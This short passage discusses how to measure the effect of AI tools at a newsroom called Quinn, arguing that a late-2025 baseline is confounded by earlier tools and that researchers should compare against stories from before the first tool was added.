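A comparison with late 2025 would show what the rewrite desk changed, but Quinn has been adding AI tools for about three years, and the earlier ones had already made reporters type more. Part of any gain since January 2026 might only restore time lost to those tools, so the researchers should also look at stories from before the first one.
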